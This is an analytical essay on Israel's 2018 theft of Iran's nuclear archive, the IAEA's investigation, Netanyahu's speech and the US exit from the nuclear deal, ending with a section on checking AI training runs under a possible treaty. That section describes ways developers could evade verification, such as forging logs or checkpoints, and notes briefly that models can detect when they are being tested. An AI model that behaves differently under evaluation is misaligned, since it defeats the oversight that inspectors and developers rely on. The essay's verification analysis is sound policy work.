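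Arnold and colleagues stress that the agency must form its own judgement and "cannot be seen to be simply a tool" of Israeli or American intelligence. It therefore has to compare the stolen papers with other sources, visit the places the papers describe and take samples. This work is slow and mostly confidential, so it can look like inaction from outside.

Israel and the United States saw the IAEA's response to the archive as inaction. In November 2018, Israeli officials complained to Brian Hook, the US official in charge of Iran policy, that the agency was not taking the archive seriously, according to Porter's *Israel Leverages Dubious Nuclear Archives to Secure New IAEA Demands on Iran* (2020). Axios' *U.S. promises Israel it will press nuclear watchdog on Iran atomic archive* (2018) reported that the Trump administration had promised to press the agency. Amano criticized attempts by states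 to influence the agency's monitoring but did not name Israel, according to the Arms Control Association.

Inspectors visited the warehouse at Turquzabad, which Israel had publicly named, in February 2019, although Landau and Asculai wrote the next month that the agency was avoiding requests based on outside information so as not to provoke Iran. The visit did not become public until April. In November the agency told its Board that it had found uranium particles at a site it did not name. *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019) identified the site as the warehouse. Porter thinks the visit resulted from American pressure, but even if so, the particles are evidence the agency collected itself.

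### The objections

Iran's main objection is that the papers are forgeries supplied by an enemy. That is a reason to test them, but it does not show that the agency is barred from examining them. Iran has also argued for years that the agency's rules require it to keep its findings confidential. According to FDD, the rules protect confidential inspection information, but the agency can report to its Board, which can publish the report by majority vote.

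A more serious argument is that the Board closed the file on Iran's past weapons work in December 2015. Arnold and colleagues understood that some member states were making this argument, but they do not name the states. Russia and China later voted against a June 2020 Board resolution calling on Iran to admit inspectors to two sites, though they may not have been objecting to the use of stolen evidence.

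The argument fails for nuclear material. The Board ended its consideration of one set of questions, but the safeguards agreement remained in force, so the agency still had to check that Iran had declared all its nuclear material. The argument is stronger for weapons work that used no nuclear material, and much of the archive concerns such work. Arnold and colleagues reply that the agency has to understand this work to know where undeclared uranium might be. That justifies asking about a test chamber where the papers mention uranium, but it is a weaker reason to reopen every question about computer models or missile parts.

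### Should Israel publish everything?

Some prominent Israelis have proposed putting the whole collection online. Thousands of Farsi readers could then look for forgeries, innocent explanations and leads that Israeli analysts missed. Arnold and colleagues strongly advise against it because the collection includes detailed weapon designs. An official quoted in Ynet's *European delegations to review Iranian nuclear archive* also feared that terrorists or other states might use the material.

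The design details should stay secret, but that is not a reason to withhold the rest of the archive. Israel could remove them, as it did for the Harvard team, and release complete runs of budgets, minutes and building records. These would be more useful than another selection of striking pages because readers could see what came before and after each page. Israel might still want to protect the names of foreign experts or current intelligence leads, and it would lose control over how others interpret the archive.

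Mossad left some safes unopened, and FDD wants the IAEA to require Iran to hand over everything left behind. In a February 2019 memo, Albright and colleagues instead call for Iran to destroy its weapons archive or make it harmless under the agency's supervision, as Libya and South Africa did when they gave up their programmes. The two demands are compatible only if inspectors read the files first. Destroying them before then would remove a danger, but also the best evidence of what the seized fifth of the archive leaves out.

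## The public presentation and the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal

Israel held the seized material for three months before showing any of it publicly, and timed the announcement for an upcoming decision by President Donald Trump. The nuclear deal required the United States to keep its sanctions suspended, so Trump had to renew a set of waivers every few months. The next deadline was 12 May 2018.

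### From the raid to the speech

On 12 January 2018, nineteen days before the raid, Trump renewed the waivers and said he would not do so again unless the European governments agreed to fix the deal. "This is a last chance," he said in his *Statement on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018). He wanted stronger inspections, permanent limits on Iran, and penalties for testing long-range missiles.

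Trump may have known about the raid in advance. In July 2019 Netanyahu said he had discussed the plan with Trump at the Davos forum in January 2018, according to *Bibi Says Trump Knew In Advance Of Mossad Mission*, a Reuters report in The Forward. Netanyahu said Trump asked whether it was dangerous, and he replied that the danger was "not negligible" but the outcome justified it. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu said to have asked Trump for support ahead of Mossad operation* cites a television report that gives a similar account. These accounts make it more plausible that Cohen, the head of Mossad, also spoke to Trump about the operation that January, as an Israeli official had told the New York Times.

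After the raid, 50 Mossad analysts worked on the documents, and a separate CIA team studied copies. On 5 March Netanyahu presented a first analysis at the White House to Trump, Vice President Mike Pence, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson and National Security Adviser H.R. McMaster. These details come from Axios' *Netanyahu briefed Trump on Iran's "nuclear archive" two months ago* (2018). On 28 April Netanyahu told Trump by phone that he would publish within days, and on 29 April he told Mike Pompeo, who had just replaced Tillerson, the same in Tel Aviv.

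Israeli officials gave two explanations for the date. According to Israel Hayom, one told the New York Times that translation had caused the delay. The French president and the German chancellor had just visited Washington to ask Trump to stay in the deal, and another official told Axios more frankly, "Last week was for the Europeans, and this week is our week." Translation must have taken time, but it does not explain why Israel chose 30 April, because neither Mossad nor the CIA had finished with the documents by then.

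White House press secretary Sarah Sanders confirmed that officials had discussed the "rollout" with Israel beforehand, as Bennett (2018) reported in *White House Has Known for Weeks About Israel's Stolen Iran Documents*. Pompeo, however, told reporters on the day of the speech that he did not know why Israel had chosen that timing.

### What Netanyahu presented and left out

Netanyahu spoke on the evening of 30 April at the defence ministry in Tel Aviv, almost entirely in English. He played recordings of Iranian leaders denying that they had ever wanted nuclear weapons, then showed slides from the archive to contradict them. He ended by saying that Trump would soon decide on the deal and would surely "do the right thing". The next day Tzachi Hanegbi, an Israeli minister close to Netanyahu, told Army Radio that the speech had given Trump "ammunition" against European naivety, according to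 The Algemeiner's *Senior Israeli Official* (2018).

The speech was most misleading when Netanyahu put the IAEA's Final Assessment on the screen and quoted Iran's denial from it without mentioning that the IAEA had rejected that denial in the same report. In a CNN interview the next day, transcribed in The Iran Primer's *Netanyahu* (2018), he went further and said that Iran had received "a clean bill of health". But the IAEA had concluded that Iran ran a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. Acton, the Carnegie nuclear specialist, said the speech's lack of context struck him most, because a listener new to the subject would not know that inspectors had written about the AMAD plan for years.

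### "Has" and "had"

At about 7:30 that evening, Washington time, the White House sent reporters a statement that Iran "has a robust, clandestine nuclear weapons program". By 9:30 someone had changed "has" to "had" in the online version, according to CNN's *White House claims 'clerical error' led to drastic change in Iran statement*. A National Security Council spokesman blamed a clerical error. Bennett reported that the White House never sent out a corrected release. Both versions are still online, the first in the American Presidency Project's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Israel's Announcement* (2018) and the second in Iran Watch's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Israel’s Announcement* (2018).

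"Had" would have repeated what US intelligence agencies had said in public since 2007, but "has" accused Iran of running a weapons programme while the deal was in force, which would have been the most serious breach possible. The agencies did not believe that, and Netanyahu had shown no document to support it. The official explanation is believable, since the same sentence said the United States had "long known" about the programme. But it was a serious mistake to make twelve days before the deadline, and Sanders made light of it by telling reporters that the biggest mistake was the Obama administration's decision to enter the deal.

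Some of the reporters who caught the error misdated the halt of Iran's weapons programme. CNN wrote that, according to US intelligence, Iran had frozen the programme after the deal, and Bennett wrote that Iran had kept it "mothballed" since July 2015. US intelligence agencies had dated the halt to 2003. Either article would have led readers to think that Iran was still working on a bomb during the negotiations.

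### Netanyahu's four conclusions

Netanyahu told his audience they could draw four conclusions from the documents. The quotations below come from the text published by the Israeli Prime Minister's Office.

The documents strongly support the claim that "Iran lied about never having a nuclear weapons program." If they are authentic, as is very likely, the schedules for five warheads and the plans for a factory to make uranium parts cannot belong to a civil programme. The IAEA's 2025 finding of a past "structured" programme also supports the claim. Few of the governments involved had believed Iran's denial, so the proof surprised the public more than it did them.

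Netanyahu said that after the deal Iran continued to "preserve and expand its nuclear weapons know-how". Iran had certainly preserved it, since Mossad found the files in a warehouse two years after the deal took effect. But Netanyahu offered almost no evidence that Iran had expanded it. He pointed out that SPND, the AMAD plan's successor, had the same head and many of the same staff, but he showed no weapons work by them after 2015. Melman reported that Mossad had hoped to find proof of such work in the archive but did not. Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, concluded that the presentation showed Mossad had "no evidence of post-JCPOA violations", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Avner Cohen's Articles*.

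**"Iran lied again in 2015, when it didn't come clean to the IAEA."** This is largely right. Iran had told the agency that it had done no metalwork designed for a nuclear device, and the memos and photographs from the Shahid Mahallati workshop contradict that. It had also denied working on multi-point initiation in a hemisphere, a way of setting off a shell of explosive at many points at once so that it squeezes the core evenly. Netanyahu showed one document on this and said there were hundreds more. The IAEA's later assessment that Iran tested full-scale implosion systems in 2003 also makes that denial hard to believe. Netanyahu overstated one point by telling viewers that Iran had denied that the AMAD plan existed, when it had actually denied that the plan was part of a weapons programme.

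Netanyahu's conclusion that "the nuclear deal is based on lies" is his weakest. Acton pointed out on the day of the speech that "everyone involved in negotiating the JCPOA assumed that Iran was lying". He said the negotiators designed the deal as a "face-saving way out" and chose not to force a confession because they wanted an agreement. Richard Nephew, a former State Department official who helped negotiate the deal, told the Washington Post that the documents were important for the history of the programme but not a revelation about where it stood during the talks.

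Netanyahu replied to this argument on CNN, saying that governments would not have made the deal if they had known in 2015 what he now knew. The negotiators did not know what the tunnel at Parchin was for, or that Iran was keeping a large collection of weapons records, and they might have demanded access to both had they known. But that does not mean they would have abandoned an agreement whose main purpose was to limit uranium and plutonium.

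### How the IAEA and other governments responded

The IAEA responded on 1 May with a short statement that mentioned neither Israel nor the archive. The statement repeated the agency's 2015 findings and noted that its Board had closed the issue. It neither endorsed nor rebutted Netanyahu's case, but readers could see that the agency had never fully cleared Iran.

European governments accepted much of the evidence but saw it as a reason to keep the deal. Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, argued in his *Foreign Secretary statement on Prime Minister Netanyahu’s Iran speech* (2018) that Iran's secret research before 2003 "shows why we need the intrusive inspections" under the deal. The French foreign ministry said the details confirmed, at first sight, that part of Iran's programme had not been civilian. A German spokesman said doubts about Iran's programme were the reason for the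 deal. The Iran Primer (2018) collects these statements, along with one from China that cited ten IAEA reports verifying Iran's compliance. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told Netanyahu by phone that all parties must observe the deal.

Federica Mogherini, the European Union's foreign policy chief, identified the central weakness of the speech as an argument for withdrawal when she said that Netanyahu had "not put into question Iran's compliance" with its 2015 commitments. In her *Response by HR/VP Mogherini regarding Israeli Prime Minister Netanyahu’s presentation on Iran* (2018), she added that any country with evidence of a breach should take it to the IAEA or to the commission that oversaw the deal.

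### Did Iran break the deal?

Critics accused Iran of breaking the deal both by keeping the archive and by denying the AMAD plan's purpose in 2015.

Within hours of the speech, Pompeo said that Iran's deception was "inconsistent" with its pledge never to "seek, develop, or acquire any nuclear weapons", in a statement reproduced in The Iran Primer's *US Response to Israeli Claims on Iran*. Mark Dubowitz, the head of FDD, agreed. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker concluded in a later paper that Iran had probably violated the pledge by keeping such a thorough archive, according to The Tower. In the paper itself, the Institute for Science and International Security also wrote, more cautiously, that Iran "might still be in breach" of its undertakings.

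Iran promised not to seek nuclear weapons, and keeping old designs breaks that promise only if Iran kept them in order to build one. The two sides disagree about why Iran kept them. Section T of the deal also permanently bans various weaponization activities, but storing records of earlier work is not obviously one of them.

Neither Pompeo nor Netanyahu pressed the charge of a violation very far. When a reporter asked Pompeo whether the documents showed one, he said, "We'll leave that to lawyers." Netanyahu told CNN that "keeping or not violating a dangerous deal" did not make the deal less dangerous, which comes close to conceding that Iran was complying. On 9 May, the day after the American withdrawal, the head of the IAEA confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* (2018) that Iran was carrying out its nuclear-related commitments.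 His statement is good evidence about Iran's uranium and centrifuges, which inspectors had measured and counted. But the inspectors had not yet studied the archive, so he could not have been ruling on whether Iran was entitled to keep it.

FDD gives a reason to be wary of the agency's silence, arguing that IAEA leaders hesitated to examine Iranian activities that might violate the deal because they feared the evidence would undermine it. Amano answered in an October 2018 statement that the agency "does not take any information at face value".

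The charge about Iran's 2015 answers to the IAEA looks stronger because those answers were false, but the Board's vote that December weakens it. The Final Assessment included both Iran's denial and the agency's contrary finding, and the Board's members, including the United States, still voted to close the file. The United States could hardly argue later that the denial alone had broken the deal, though it could fairly say the archive showed that Iran had lied more extensively than Washington had realised.

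Undeclared uranium falls under Iran's safeguards agreement, regardless of what the nuclear deal said. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* records that the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with that agreement on 12 June 2025. PIR Center's *The JCPOA and the Integrity of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2025) objects that no IAEA report from 2003 to 2025 found signs that Iran had diverted safeguarded material to other uses. Both statements can be true, since material that Iran never declared was never under safeguards. The best legal case to come out of the investigation therefore concerns old uranium and the safeguards agreement, which predates the nuclear deal. The documents show bad faith over the deal much more clearly than they show a breach of it.

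### Why did Iran keep the files?

Netanyahu asked why Iran would hide its files and "meticulously catalogue" them unless it meant to use them later. Albright made the same point on the day of the speech, telling Bloomberg that the collection was "intended to be used later for reconstitution". When a reporter suggested to Pompeo that Iran might have wanted a historical record, he joked that the world could decide whether the files were meant for "the Iranian museum".

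Netanyahu's question combines two decisions that need separate explanations, hiding the files and keeping them. Hiding them is weak evidence of Iran's plans, because a government that had denied having a weapons programme would hide the proof whatever it meant to do next. Keeping them is stronger evidence. Burning the papers would have been safer than moving them around Tehran, so somebody in authority thought they were worth the risk.

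The most likely reason Iran kept the warhead designs and test results was to build a weapon later, since they have few other uses. That does not explain everything in the safes, such as the folders recording what officials had told inspectors. Bureaucracies also often keep records because nobody wants to be the person who destroyed them, though that does not explain well why Iran took so much trouble over these records.

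Wanting the option of building a bomb is also different from having decided to build one. The 2007 US intelligence estimate had already judged, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was "keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons". The archive strongly supports that judgement. It supports less strongly Netanyahu's claim on CNN that Iran could use its stored knowledge to make a bomb "very quickly", because Iran would still have needed fissile material, which the deal was limiting in 2018.

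### Did the archive change Trump's decision?

Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May, four days before the deadline. In his *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), he said the deal had at its heart a "giant fiction" that Iran wanted only peaceful nuclear energy. He said, "Today, we have definitive proof that this Iranian promise was a lie," and cited the documents that Israel had published the week before. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, rated his sentence about the documents "Known since 2008".

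Trump devoted only a couple of sentences of the speech to the archive. He spent much more of it on the deal's expiry dates, its inspection rules, Iran's missiles and Iran's conduct in the region, all of which he had complained about before the raid. He also said that Iran could reach the verge of a bomb "even if Iran fully complies", so his case did not depend on showing that Iran had cheated. In a fact sheet, the White House likewise argued that the deal had enriched Iran and at best delayed its pursuit of weapons.

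The timing is strong evidence that the archive did not change Trump's mind. He had issued his ultimatum in January, before Mossad had the files, and none of his demands then concerned Iran's past. According to an Associated Press report reprinted by Truthdig and based on interviews with a dozen officials, diplomats and advisers, the administration had been preparing to leave since January, and Trump had told aides that he would not waive the sanctions again. The report does not mention the archive. On the day of Netanyahu's speech, Trump said that what he had learned showed he had been "100 percent right", which suggests that it confirmed a view he already held.

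Trump's ultimatum was not yet a final decision to leave the deal. Tillerson and Mattis had twice persuaded him to stay in it, according to WRAL's *Clashing Views on Iran Reflect a New Balance of Power*, a New York Times report. On 4 May Pompeo was still telling European diplomats that there was a small chance of saving the deal. The two sides had agreed on about 90 percent of a supplementary text but were stuck on the American demand that the limits on enrichment be permanent, which the Europeans thought would itself violate the deal.

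The same report suggests a better explanation for why Trump did not back away a third time. Between March and May he had replaced Tillerson with Pompeo and McMaster with John Bolton, who had wanted to scrap the deal almost from the day it was signed. Only Mattis was left to argue for staying. He had attended the 5 March meeting where Netanyahu presented the first analysis of the files, and two months later he still opposed leaving. There is no sign that the documents changed anyone's mind in the cabinet.

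People who were involved have described the archive's influence in different ways, often to their own advantage:

- **Netanyahu** told members of his party in July 2018 that "we convinced the US president" to leave, in a video reported in The Hill's *Video shows Netanyahu saying he convinced Trump to pull out*. A year later he claimed less, saying only that the archive had "helped to validate his decision".
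- **Yossi Cohen** told an interviewer in 2025 that the raid was a turning point that influenced the withdrawal, according to WBTO. But he also recalled that Trump had called it "the worst deal ever" when he first took office.
- **Bolton** said five days after the withdrawal that Trump had opposed the deal with "complete consistency" since his campaign, as Harris (2018) reported in *Europeans Should Have Known Trump Would Abandon Iran Deal, Bolton Says*. In an article of his own that the White House republished, Bolton cited the archive as a sign that the United States and Israel had common enemies.
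- **Kim Darroch**, the British ambassador in Washington, wrote in a leaked cable of May 2018 that the motives were "ideological and personality reasons – it was Obama's deal", according to the South China Morning Post.

Darroch's cable deserves more weight than the others because he was writing privately to his own government at the time, though he was also frustrated after months of failed persuasion. Iran's president, Rouhani, also later linked the theft to the withdrawal, but he had a reason to blame his country's security services for the loss of the deal, his main achievement.

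Netanyahu's word "validate" is probably close to the truth. Trump would very likely have left the deal in May 2018 without the archive. The archive let him say that Iran had been caught lying, which was easier to explain on television than a dispute about when centrifuge limits expire. It may also have made him more confident or less patient with the Europeans, but nobody present at the discussions has given evidence of that.

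### Opposite lessons

Supporters and critics of the deal agreed that Iran had lied about the AMAD plan but disagreed about how to respond.

In The Hill, Albright and Heinonen called Iran's keeping of the archive a "transgression" that weakened both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's credibility. They argued that other countries that wanted the bomb would be watching, so Iran should have to open the archive to inspectors and then destroy it under supervision. In response to diplomats in Vienna who feared that exposing the old plans would destabilise the deal, they doubted that leaving weapons plans in Iran's hands would create stability once Iran began to expand enrichment again.

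Ernest Moniz and Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who had run the US Department of Energy under Obama, reached the opposite conclusion in the Belfer Center's *Commentary on “The Iran Nuclear Archive”*, published in May 2019. Moniz had been one of the deal's main negotiators, so he was defending his own work. They argued that the archive vindicated the negotiators' focus on fissile material. The negotiators had aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough for one bomb, and they did not count the time needed to build the weapon itself. Their calculation would therefore hold even if Iran knew more about warheads than they had thought.

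The two former officials also argued that Iran's reluctance to use uranium in tests, for fear of leaving traces, showed the value of getting inspectors to suspect sites quickly. The deal gave the IAEA access within 24 days. This is a good argument for inspections, but it also shows their limits, because an engineer who practises with tungsten leaves no uranium behind. The deal's negotiators still needed some way to detect that kind of work. The former officials accepted that the archive raised questions worth pursuing.

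Much of this disagreement is about whether the United States could have got a better deal. If sanctions could force Iran to confess and give up enrichment, settling for less in 2015 was a mistake, and the archive showed how much Iran had been allowed to keep. If they could not, leaving the deal gave up real limits in exchange for a more accurate account of the past. An article in Responsible Statecraft (2020) took the second view, warning that if Iran left the deal and the treaty, the loss of access to its current work would "dwarf" any gain from studying its work before 2004.

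Some who thought the archive important did not want Trump to leave the deal when he did. Albright said he understood Trump's motivation but called the withdrawal "a big risk", and Dubowitz would have preferred an agreement with the Europeans first, according to The Iran Primer's *Exiting the Deal Part 8* (2018). Nephew (2019) wrote in *The Imminent Iran Nuclear Crisis, Atomic Archive and Path Forward* that Iran had complied fully with the deal until the American withdrawal. In June 2019 Iran announced that it would soon exceed the deal's limit of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

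### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

By 2025 the archive mattered mainly because of how inspectors had used it. On 12 June the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, drawing on the agency's investigation of old AMAD sites. The seized photographs had probably helped the agency locate at least some of those sites. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. The finding gave Israel a useful argument, but it concerned work from the early 2000s and was not evidence that Iran was building a weapon in 2025.

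Cohen linked the raid to the bombing in more personal terms. According to a review of his memoir in Quillette (2025), he called the June 2025 strikes, in which Israel killed nine nuclear scientists within minutes, "the fulfilment of my life's work".

*Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Netanyahu made the case for a second war at the White House in February 2026, and that Trump told him it "sounds good to me". Trump's advisers thought he was impressed by the promise of what Israel's military and intelligence services could do, as he had been before the strikes of June 2025. The 2018 raid may have helped build those services' reputation, regardless of what the documents contributed. A documentary broadcast by KQED traces the roots of the war to Netanyahu's years-long campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which included the 2018 speech.

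On the day of that speech, Acton had warned that if the deal collapsed, Iran might stockpile more uranium at higher enrichment, and that this "could ultimately end in a war". Both happened, though many other decisions by all three governments came in between, and critics of the deal can answer that its limits on enrichment were going to expire anyway. Inspections have also been lost, as Moniz and Sherwood-Randall feared, though bombing did more to cause this than they could have foreseen. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IAEA has stopped almost all its safeguards work in Iran since the second war began.

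## Using stolen records to check claims about past AI development

Suppose a company or government denies that it ever trained a particular AI model, and a rival produces stolen files that record the training. Outsiders would have to ask, as with the archive, whether the files are authentic, what the thief left out, and whether independent evidence confirms them. The dispute might arise under a treaty limiting the size of AI models that anyone could train. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted proposals and studied how inspectors could enforce them.

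Training an AI model sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. This takes so many calculations that developers usually run them on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what a developer did with its chips. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

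Intelligence agencies can work without the accused developer's cooperation. But Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find intelligence harder to verify, a problem the archive also had. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would rely mainly on member governments for intelligence, and acknowledges that they might still miss a hidden project.

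This literature is mostly about detecting violations as they happen, with inspectors and equipment already in place. The archive's lessons about stolen files are inferences from one nuclear case, and some are weaker for AI because it differs from nuclear weapons.

### The records a training run leaves

Scher observes that research is difficult and researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so they often leave a paper trail. He suggests that a treaty could require AI developers to keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing work for inspectors. Most developers already keep such records for their own use, and some of these records have matching ones outside the organisation.

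| Record | What it could show | Who else might hold a matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which chips ran a program, and when | A cloud company, if the developer rented the chips |
| Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training | How the weights changed | Usually nobody |
| Code history | Who changed the training program, and when | A company that hosts the code |
| Chip purchases | How many chips the developer could have used | The manufacturer, shippers and customs |
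| Power bills | How much electricity a site used | The utility |
| Staff messages | What managers wanted and what they knew | The recipients |

Investigators should distinguish plans from results, as with the AMAD schedules. A request to reserve 100,000 chips would show that someone wanted a large training run, but investigators would need the job logs and checkpoints to tell whether it took place. Staff messages would be the best evidence of intent. A message about how to describe the run to inspectors would resemble the remarks at Iran's 2003 meetings, and readers would need the whole conversation to be sure what it meant.

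Thieves might well leave behind most of the checkpoints, which are the most useful files because they are much harder to forge than logs or messages. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying one would take about four and a half hours, and copying 1,000 would take about six months. Logs and messages are far smaller, so a thief in a hurry would probably take those and few checkpoints.

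A large training run also involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors publicly credited by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google DeepMind for Gemini. Investigators could ask some of them about the stolen files. As in the AMAD plan, though, staff who worked on one part might not know the size or purpose of the whole. The number of witnesses may fall as AI systems take over more of the work. Scher thinks these systems could be doing all of it by the time a treaty takes effect.

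### Ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand?

An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how outside records could settle a dispute. A developer declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 10^25 operations

Stolen job logs show 100,000 chips running for the same 30 days and at the same speed as in the developer's account, for a total of about 10^26 operations. If a treaty required inspections for any run above 3 × 10^25 operations, the run would be well over the limit according to the logs, even though the developer's account would place it well under.

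If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, it uses about one megawatt-hour in 30 days, or 720 hours.

| | Developer's declaration | Stolen logs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations | About 10^25 | About 10^26 |
| Average power | 14 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
| Electricity in 30 days | About 10,000 megawatt-hours | About 100,000 megawatt-hours |

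The utility that supplied the site would have metered its electricity for billing. Neither the developer nor the thief wrote those records, and a faulty meter or inefficient cooling could not plausibly explain a tenfold gap. If the site did nothing else that month, the utility's records would show which account was right.

The bill would be much weaker evidence if the site also did other work. The developer might admit to having 100,000 chips but say that 90,000 of them were used to answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues say that measurements such as power draw may help distinguish training from everyday use of a model, but are too coarse to do so alone. A monthly total is coarser still. Their more precise method compares sensor readings with the work a developer has declared, to see whether the chips used more power than that work needed. This requires installing sensors before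 the run, so it cannot be used to check an old run at an unmonitored site.

A developer could also have split the training among ten sites or generated its own power, and investigators would then need several sets of records, perhaps including a gas supplier's. Or it could have used 10,000 chips for 300 days, which performs the same 10^26 operations and uses the same 100,000 megawatt-hours without ever drawing more than 14 megawatts. Investigators would therefore have to compare the bills with the dates in the logs. If the accused party is a government that owns the utility, the bills are not independent evidence.

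Even a perfect match would not rule out forgery, because an agency that had seen the power bills could write job logs to fit them. Outsiders had the same difficulty with the plan of the Parchin tunnel, because Israeli intelligence already knew the tunnel existed. The test is most convincing if nobody outside the utility and the developer could have known the power figures when the logs appeared.

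None of this helps much with small research projects. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common AI chip. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips would use about eight megawatt-hours in 30 days, which would hardly stand out on a large office building's electricity bill. Similarly, satellites could see Iran's enrichment plants but not its warhead modelling. If the parallel holds, stolen documents will matter most for secret AI research, where there is the least other evidence to check them against.

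### Fingerprints lodged in advance

A developer can make its files much easier to authenticate later by depositing fingerprints of them. The usual fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The hash does not reveal the file's contents, so a developer could give inspectors the hashes of its logs, code and checkpoints every week without handing over the files. Scher discusses a similar idea, a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's code that inspectors could audit later.

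If a stolen file turned up years later, inspectors could calculate its hash and look for it in the register. A match would show that the developer had registered that exact file by the date of the entry. The file could still contain false statements, since the developer could have doctored a log before registering it.

The absence of a match would be weaker evidence, because a developer hiding a training run would be unlikely to register its records. A missing hash could therefore mean either that the file was forged or that the developer had concealed it. The register would be most useful for detecting forged additions to declared records, which are the hardest forgeries to rule out in the Iranian archive. Registered hashes would settle whether a handwritten note or a date in blue ink was on the original.

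The party that steals records could use the same technique. If Israel had scanned the seized material and published one hash of the entire collection when the material reached Tel Aviv, it could later have shown that it had added nothing since. The hash would not have ruled out that someone had added pages before then, but publishing it would have taken almost no effort and revealed no secrets.

Some newer work applies the idea to a model's answers. FlashProve, a prototype that the AI company Anthropic describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), lets a provider commit to a set of weights and later prove that a particular reply came from that model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.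 Producing the proof has an overhead of roughly 72 to 94 times compared with running the model normally.

Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. In a dispute over theft, investigators could check whether the stolen weights were those of a public model by comparing the model's proven replies with replies from the weights. The comparison would not show how much computing went into training, and it would be impossible for a model the developer had never offered to anyone.

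### Repeating part of the training

Checkpoints allow a stronger test. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains proof-of-learning, in which a developer hands over its checkpoints and a record of the data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the same data, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the next checkpoint. Some difference is normal because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

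Repeating a sample of a run takes far less computation than repeating all of it. If the larger run in the example had 1,000 equal segments, each would contain about 10^23 operations, which 1,000 chips could repeat in about three days. Repeating ten segments would take 1% of the original run's computation. If 30% of the segments were fake and the test always caught a fake one, checking ten at random would have a 97% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.7^10). If 5% were fake, the chance would be only 40%.

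A dishonest developer may still be able to pass this test by constructing checkpoints without doing the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to close this gap with "Proof-of-Training-Data", a way to show which data produced a set of weights. In one technique, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, so that it cannot pick a convenient seed afterwards. Another relies on models temporarily fitting recently seen data too closely. A verifier can look for this effect in a checkpoint to test whether the training included a given piece of data. In their experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from proof-of-learning research.

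Later assessments have been more cautious. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. In 2026, Scher wrote that Choi and colleagues' methods needed more research before inspectors could rely on them.

Stolen records are also harder to check because proof-of-learning and its successors were designed for a developer that wants to convince inspectors. Here the developer denies everything and its accuser supplies the files. The developer would not have committed to a random seed for a run it meant to hide. A partial re-run and the test for recently seen data could still work if the thief had taken consecutive checkpoints, the data and the code.

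A successful check would show that somebody had trained the model in that way, but not who. A state with enough chips could train a model itself and attribute it to a rival. The run of 10^26 operations would cost about $144 million at two dollars an hour for each chip, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. That is a lot to spend on a forgery, though a state could reuse checkpoints from a model it was training anyway. Investigators would still need purchase records, power bills or witnesses to connect the model to the accused developer.

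### Forging files without paper or ink

Logs and messages are much easier to fabricate than checkpoints. Israel could, in principle, let a laboratory test the paper and ink of the archive's originals. A copied log has no paper or ink to test, and anyone who can edit it can change the dates. The archive's size was also evidence against complete forgery, but size is weaker evidence that digital files are genuine. A language model can now write thousands of plausible staff messages, with real names and jargon if the forger supplies some genuine examples.

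Computing also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors found at Varamin 16 years after Iran demolished the plant. A developer can delete its checkpoints and use the chips for other work. Any chips and buildings that remain show only what the developer could have done.

The finished model, if it still exists, may be the nearest thing to a physical trace. Scher suggests testing models for improvements that the declared computing and research cannot explain. But researchers cannot predict a model's capabilities well from the amount of computing used, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. He concludes that unexpected results can justify only further investigation.

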